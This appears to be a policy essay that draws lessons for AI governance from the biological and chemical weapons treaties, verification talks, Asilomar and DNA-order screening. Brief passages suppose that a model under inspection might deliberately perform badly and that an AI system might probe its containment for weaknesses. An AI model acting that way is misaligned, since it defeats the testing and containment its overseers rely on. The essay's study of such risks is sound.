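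Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, which gives modest reason for hope. The hotline did not limit any weapons, but the partial test ban followed within two months, the NPT within five years, and the first limits on the superpowers' own missiles within nine. The hotline probably did not cause those agreements, since fear after the Cuban missile crisis led to both the hotline and the test ban. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

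### Calls for a ban

Campaigners want a ban on developing superintelligence, which would go much further than a hotline. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act before another warning shot. The treaty drafted by MIRI's researchers would implement such a ban by limiting chips and research.

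Unlike the Baruch Plan, a ban on something that does not exist yet has the advantage that no government would have to hand over a weapon it already owns. The superpowers agreed to such a ban in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which they promised not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. They gave up little, since missiles on the ground could already deliver them. Governments and companies expect superintelligence to be enormously valuable, so they would be giving up far more, unless they came to believe that they could not control it.

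A ban would have little direct effect if the leading states did not join. More than 70 countries have joined the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has. Smaller countries could have leverage over AI that they lack over warheads, because the Netherlands and Taiwan are essential to making advanced chips. But both depend heavily on the United States for their security and would be unlikely to use that leverage against American wishes.

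## Biological and chemical weapons: a ban without inspection and a ban with it

Even a ban that all the leading states join can fail. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. The Soviet government was already setting up a new biological weapons programme, which became the largest in history. The convention has no inspectors who could have found it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, inspectors visit private factories. Both treaties cover technologies that in some ways resemble AI more than uranium does.

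### Ordinary equipment and living copies

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on two materials that few states can make, but biological weapons don't depend on any comparable material. Dangerous microbes occur in nature, hospitals and research collections, and the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) explains that an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme. A weapon maker needs knowledge most of all, and much of it is tacit. Medicine and farming depend on modern biology, so no government would give it up to remove the danger.

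Microbes also reproduce, so someone who takes a little from a freezer can grow more. The laboratory may never notice the loss, and nuclear-style accounting would not reveal it. A virus's genetic sequence is text, and in 2002 researchers at Stony Brook, New York, reported building poliovirus from a published sequence, using DNA ordered from a company. Copying a microbe is still harder than copying a model's weights, because it takes a laboratory and some skill.

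### A ban on purposes

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from making or keeping microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this test a general-purpose criterion, and the treaty uses it instead of a list of forbidden germs. A vaccine company may keep a deadly bacterium, but a government that grew the same bacterium for bombs would break the treaty.

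This wording covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972. In August 2026, the chairman of the current talks on the convention mentioned recent reports of AI-designed viruses. The convention needs no amendment to cover them. The drawback is that the ban depends on purpose, which inspectors cannot see. A scientist who studies how an attacker might spread a disease, in order to prepare a defence, does some of the same work an attacker would. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed secret American projects of this kind. Officials called them defensive, but some critics thought they came close to breaching the convention.

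The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member states, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members must destroy any biological weapons or convert them to peaceful use, help nobody else acquire them, and prevent their development at home. A state that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any permanent member of the council can veto the request. Russia made such a request in 2022, with accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. Since 1987 members have been supposed to report each year on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, but many don't, and nobody checks the reports that are submitted. Wasil and colleagues put the convention's permanent staff at three in 2024, while the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention has about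 500.

### A weapons programme behind civilian doors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to expand theirs using new genetic engineering techniques. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a top-secret 1971 order that established Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Wasil and colleagues state that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people.

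The Soviet biological weapons programme was kept more secret than the country's nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 an accidental release from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the full extent of the programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention.

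The lack of inspection also fed Soviet suspicion. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Security officers told Biopreparat's scientists that the Americans had moved their programme to universities and companies. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that the United States had encouraged such suspicion in the late 1960s with a disinformation campaign falsely implying that it had a clandestine programme. Regular inspections might have given Soviets who doubted this claim some evidence. But they might have changed little, since Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence could see from their own reports that the Americans had stopped.

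This history is a good reason not to rely on an unverified ban on dangerous AI. Many of the Soviet institutes were in plain sight, but their purpose was secret. Satellites can likewise find a large data centre but can't show whether the model inside is for medicine or for weapons. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would rely partly on whistleblowers to expose forbidden research, yet tens of thousands of Soviet employees kept their secret for well over a decade. They lived in a police state, so employees of an American company would probably leak sooner. But a secret AI project would need far fewer people, which would make a leak less likely.

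### Verification talks from 1991 to 2026

In 1991 members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of experts to study whether verification was technically possible. From 1995 a second group negotiated a legally binding protocol, with declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that a country violating the ban could still hide significant work at sites it didn't have to declare. American officials also feared that visits would expose companies' secrets.

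Each objection was reasonable, but fixing one problem makes the other worse. Inspectors who can go anywhere are more likely to find a hidden weapon, but they also see more drug research. The conflict is especially severe in biology because dangerous work can fit in a small site, and an honest company's most valuable secrets may be the microbes and methods an inspector would want to examine. After the rejection, members did not hold serious talks on verification again for 21 years.

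A review conference in 2022 created a working group on strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, covers the group's August meeting. By the end, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text. A deal was less close than that figure suggests, because the group decides by consensus, and if the whole document fails, nobody has to keep to the paragraphs already agreed. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the text in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned whether verification should be "legally binding". Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members also remained deeply divided over export controls. Importers want easier access to biological materials and equipment,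 while exporters want to keep the right to refuse a sale.

Much of the remaining text on verification is about what another working group should discuss. Full agreement would give the convention a scientific advisory body and a cooperation scheme, both of which it lacks, but no inspectors. The last session opened on 7 December, and delegates had five days to finish before a review conference in 2027. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres told delegates the convention still has no way to verify compliance. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the process might implode without a deal.

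In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel saw a political opportunity but noted in December 2025 that nothing further had happened. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, although it could help them compare and interpret information. It might flag, for instance, that a country's imports and published research do not match its annual report, but someone with a right of entry would still have to find out why.

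### A strong norm or an unwanted weapon

No state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since Japan attacked China with them before and during the Second World War. *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (Bentley, 2023) attributes much of this restraint to a taboo. People find deliberate infection disgusting, indiscriminate and impossible to flee, and American negotiators said they wanted the convention to put that feeling into law. Bentley points out that the United States did not restart its programme after Biopreparat was exposed. A competing explanation is that armies avoided these weapons because they are hard to make and control, may infect the attacker's own side, and could provoke retaliation in kind.

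Nixon's decision does not fit either account well. The biologist Matthew Meselson had asked why the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, would want to pioneer a way of making war so cheap that almost anyone could launch a deadly attack. He feared that others would be able to use the weapons effectively. Cross (2021) recounts that Henry Kissinger passed Meselson's reports to Nixon, who found the argument convincing. A powerful state can therefore support a ban out of self-interest, because it loses most when a cheap weapon spreads.

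The Soviet case fits neither reading well. Some defence officials thought biological weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear weapons, but they lost the argument, so low military value did not prevent the programme. The norm did not prevent it either, though it probably made cheating less useful, because Soviet leaders hid the programme even from most of their own general staff, and officers cannot easily plan a war around a weapon they do not know about.

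Chemical weapons help separate the two explanations. They carry a similar stigma, and the Geneva Protocol banned their use in war in 1925. Iraq still used them against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and Syria's government used them in its civil war. The weapons were effective in both cases because most victims had little protection. A norm seems to restrain governments best when they have little reason to break it. This is encouraging for a ban on using AI to cause epidemics, which few governments want to do, but much less so for a ban on building the most capable AI.

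### Inspectors in private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Like the biological treaty, it bases its ban on intended use, so it covers any toxic chemical meant for a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a list. Its three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals companies must declare and which sites inspectors visit.

| Category | What it contains | Main rule |
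|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and their closest ingredients | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some commercial uses | Declare plants above a yearly limit of between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | Bulk industrial chemicals, including some old weapons such as phosgene | Declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
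| Other organic chemicals | Much of the ordinary chemical industry | Declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year |

The purpose rule also covers chemicals that aren't on the schedules. Chlorine is unlisted because water companies and factories use so much of it, but a government that drops it on a town violates the convention. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which was also unlisted. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year, the first change to the schedules since the treaty began. The attack was already a violation, but before the change no company or government had a specific duty to declare Novichoks.

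The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations. Before the Covid-19 pandemic it inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of nearly 5,000, usually with two to five days' notice. It visits plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals more often. If it had chosen sites at random, each plant would have had about a 5% chance of a visit in any year and a 40% chance over ten years. Inspectors can bring an instrument that identifies chemicals in a sample, with software that reports only those relevant to the treaty. A company can therefore show that it is not making a nerve agent while keeping its other chemicals confidential.

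Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. No state is known to have requested one. Governments may fear provoking a challenge in return, or looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing, so the power's main effect may be to deter violations.

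The OPCW's clearest success is verified destruction. Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors watched operators destroy them. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Destruction was easier because both superpowers regarded these stocks as an expensive burden by the 1990s. But each could also confirm that the other was giving them up, which the Soviet visitors of 1972 could not do.

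### Syria

Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away for destruction within a year. The government kept some of its weapons and went on using sarin and chlorine. International investigators blamed it for several attacks, but Russia protected it in the Security Council. In 2018 members gave the OPCW the power to identify perpetrators itself, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 chemical weapons sites, compared with the 27 Assad had declared.

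Syria was a hard test of the Chemical Weapons Convention because it joined under threat during a war. Russia's conduct is also a bad sign, because Russia was a founding member. In 2017, inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Months later, Britain blamed the Russian state for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The United States has since accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

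Inspection therefore added less than the contrast with the biological treaty first suggests. The OPCW has checked governments' declarations well but, like the IAEA in Iraq, has been poor at finding what they hid. Still, it removed most of the world's chemical weapons, and when Syria broke the rules, an international body gathered evidence and identified who was responsible. Members of the biological convention could do neither in the case of Sverdlovsk.

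### Whether a data centre is more like a factory or a laboratory

To inspectors, a large data centre would resemble a chemical plant. It is a conspicuous building owned by a company with secrets to protect, and rules can apply above a certain size. Companies could declare training runs as chemical companies declare tonnages. But the chemical industry's 200-tonne threshold has not changed since 1993, whereas a threshold for computation would have to fall as algorithms improve.

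AI development is closer to work in a biology laboratory, because the same chips and much of the same code serve harmless and dangerous projects. Chemical inspectors can use an instrument to identify listed chemicals because each has a known signature, but nobody knows what pattern of numbers in a model's weights would show that it can design a pathogen or deceive its operators. Inspectors would have to test the model's behaviour, and it might deliberately perform badly.

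The industry's attitude also matters. American chemical manufacturers helped negotiators design the inspections, partly because few of their products were on the lists and they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. Drug companies resisted the biological protocol because inspectors might have seen the research their future profits depended on. Frontier AI developers resemble the drug companies in this respect. Anthropic invited METR in but redacted much of what METR learned about its research methods.

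Training a frontier model is more like running a chemical plant, so a system of declarations and inspections is plausible. Modifying a published model on 16 chips is more like work in a small laboratory, which inspectors would probably never find. An agreement based on the chemical weapons ban would therefore have the same gap as chip controls, and other measures would have to address much of the misuse of existing models.

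### Asilomar and the oversight of risky research

Biologists developed some of those measures without a treaty. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February more than 150 scientists, lawyers, journalists and others met at Asilomar, California, to decide what to do next. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, the attendees estimated the risk of each kind of experiment and matched safety rules to it. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw the dangers of other people's experiments but not of their own. Most of the research could resume, but Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* notes that the recommendations included a moratorium on some experiments.

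MIRI's *New report* (2015) remarks that people sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists spotting a new technology's dangers and acting in time. The scientists organised a pause that held, which Szilard had failed to do in 1939. It is unclear whether they prevented any harm, because the accidents they feared never happened and regulators soon relaxed the rules. The pause was also fairly easy to keep because it lasted only months, the field was small, and most researchers depended on public money. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar recommendations a condition of its grants. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and agreed on a set of principles, but no funder had comparable power over the companies building the technology.

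The organisers in 1975 also left biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet programme was starting to apply the same techniques to them. Self-regulation by scientists can reduce accidents among those who take part, but it does little to stop a government that is cheating.

American oversight of risky research still applies mostly to work the government funds, so privately funded work largely escapes it. After the dispute over the influenza papers, the government stopped funding some experiments from 2014 to 2017 and then required a special review of new ones. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, a deadline they missed. Britain and the European Union regulate the research itself, whoever funds it. Laboratories there must notify the authorities before working with dangerous genetically modified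 microbes, or get their consent for the riskiest work. This approach is the more useful model for AI because private companies fund most frontier development.

### Pathogen lists and DNA orders

Many countries also control who may keep the most dangerous pathogens. In 1995 an American with ties to white supremacists used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by post. Congress responded with controls on transfers, and after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, it required laboratories to register and staff to pass a background check. A similar British law, passed in 2001, requires laboratories to tell the government what they hold. EU countries have their own rules on possession, and a common EU regulation controls exports.

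These lists don't stop an attacker who has permission to work with a listed pathogen. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax attacker was a scientist at an army laboratory who was authorized to work with anthrax. The lists also protect stored samples, which matters less if someone can order a pathogen's DNA and build the pathogen from it.

Companies that make DNA therefore screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking that the customer is a genuine researcher with a good reason to want it. A group of leading companies has done this voluntarily since 2009, and says its members account for about 80% of the market. In the United States, a 2024 policy required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. The May 2025 order called for a new version within 90 days, but officials missed that deadline as well. Britain published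 voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory throughout the EU.

Companies that don't screen their orders matter more than their market share suggests. If companies with 90% of sales screened, they would stop a careless buyer nine times in ten, but a determined buyer could look for a supplier among the rest. A law covering every company would therefore do much more than a slightly better voluntary scheme.

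In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software failed to recognise many of them. Before publishing, they worked with DNA companies on a fix, which caught most of the redesigned sequences but not all. They gave the sensitive details to an independent body that shares them only with people who have a legitimate need. Nobody managed to set up this kind of restricted access for the influenza papers in 2012.

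### Rules for AI by purpose, capability and containment

The biological convention's rule about purposes can deal with the misuse of AI. A government that uses a model to design a biological weapon already violates the treaty, however new the model is. But a rule about purposes does almost nothing to prevent loss of control, because the danger is the same even if a company sincerely intends its superintelligence to cure diseases.

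Rules about capability apply whatever the developer intends. For example, regulators can set a threshold for training compute, or require extra precautions once a model passes a test of dangerous skills. As with the chemical schedules, companies know in advance what to declare, but the rules go out of date. The chemical convention combines a permanent ban based on purpose with lists that members can revise. This combination would suit AI too, if regulators revised the lists far more often than once in 22 years.

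The closest biological parallel to loss of control is a laboratory accident. Laboratories work at one of four levels of containment, from an ordinary bench to sealed rooms and air-supplied suits, depending on what the organism can do. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system. The comparison is limited because biologists usually know a good deal about an organism before they choose a containment level, while developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. An AI system might also search for weaknesses in its containment, which a virus does not do.

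Customer checks transfer fairly well to AI that runs on a company's servers. A developer could give trained biologists access to abilities that it withholds from anonymous accounts. Some criminals will still get through, as the NCSC's findings about illegal resellers show, much as the buyer with the false letterhead did. Developers can't check who uses a published model, so the remaining opportunity for control comes when the user needs materials.

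DNA screening is attractive because it works wherever the buyer got advice, whether from an open model, a model with stolen weights or a human expert. But it helps only against harms that require ordering DNA, so it does nothing to stop someone from using AI to break into a hospital's computers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends combining such layers, including access controls, approval for biological design work that gets stricter as the risk rises, and better public health plans for when prevention fails. If three independent checks each stop half of all attempts, one attempt in eight gets through. The checks are rarely independent, since a skilled impostor may fool both an AI company and a DNA supplier. Even so, experience in biology supports the view that several imperfect controls can reduce a risk when no single material is scarce enough to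 control. The evidence is modest, because few people have tried to cause an epidemic and nobody knows how many the controls deterred.

### The value of what states give up

The treaties are a weaker precedent for governing AI than layered safeguards such as DNA screening. Screening can still work because a DNA company can refuse a suspicious order whether the customer learned biology from a professor or a chatbot. The bans succeeded in large part because the weapons had limited value. Nixon could renounce biological weapons because he had nuclear ones, and the superpowers destroyed chemical stocks that their armies no longer wanted. Governments have no substitute for frontier AI, so a state that suspected its rival of cheating on an AI ban would have far more to lose by continuing to comply.

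States could also close their own biological weapons programmes by decree, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention restrained private companies too, but the chemical industry stood to lose very little from it.

A narrower agreement would fit the precedent better. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to help anyone acquire biological weapons and to prevent their development at home. Those duties arguably require governments to stop companies from releasing models that would substantially help someone make such a weapon. Members can record this shared interpretation at a review conference without amending the treaty, and the next conference is due in 2027. This would give states a common rule against one kind of misuse, though they would still have to decide how much help is too much and trust one another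 to test models for it.
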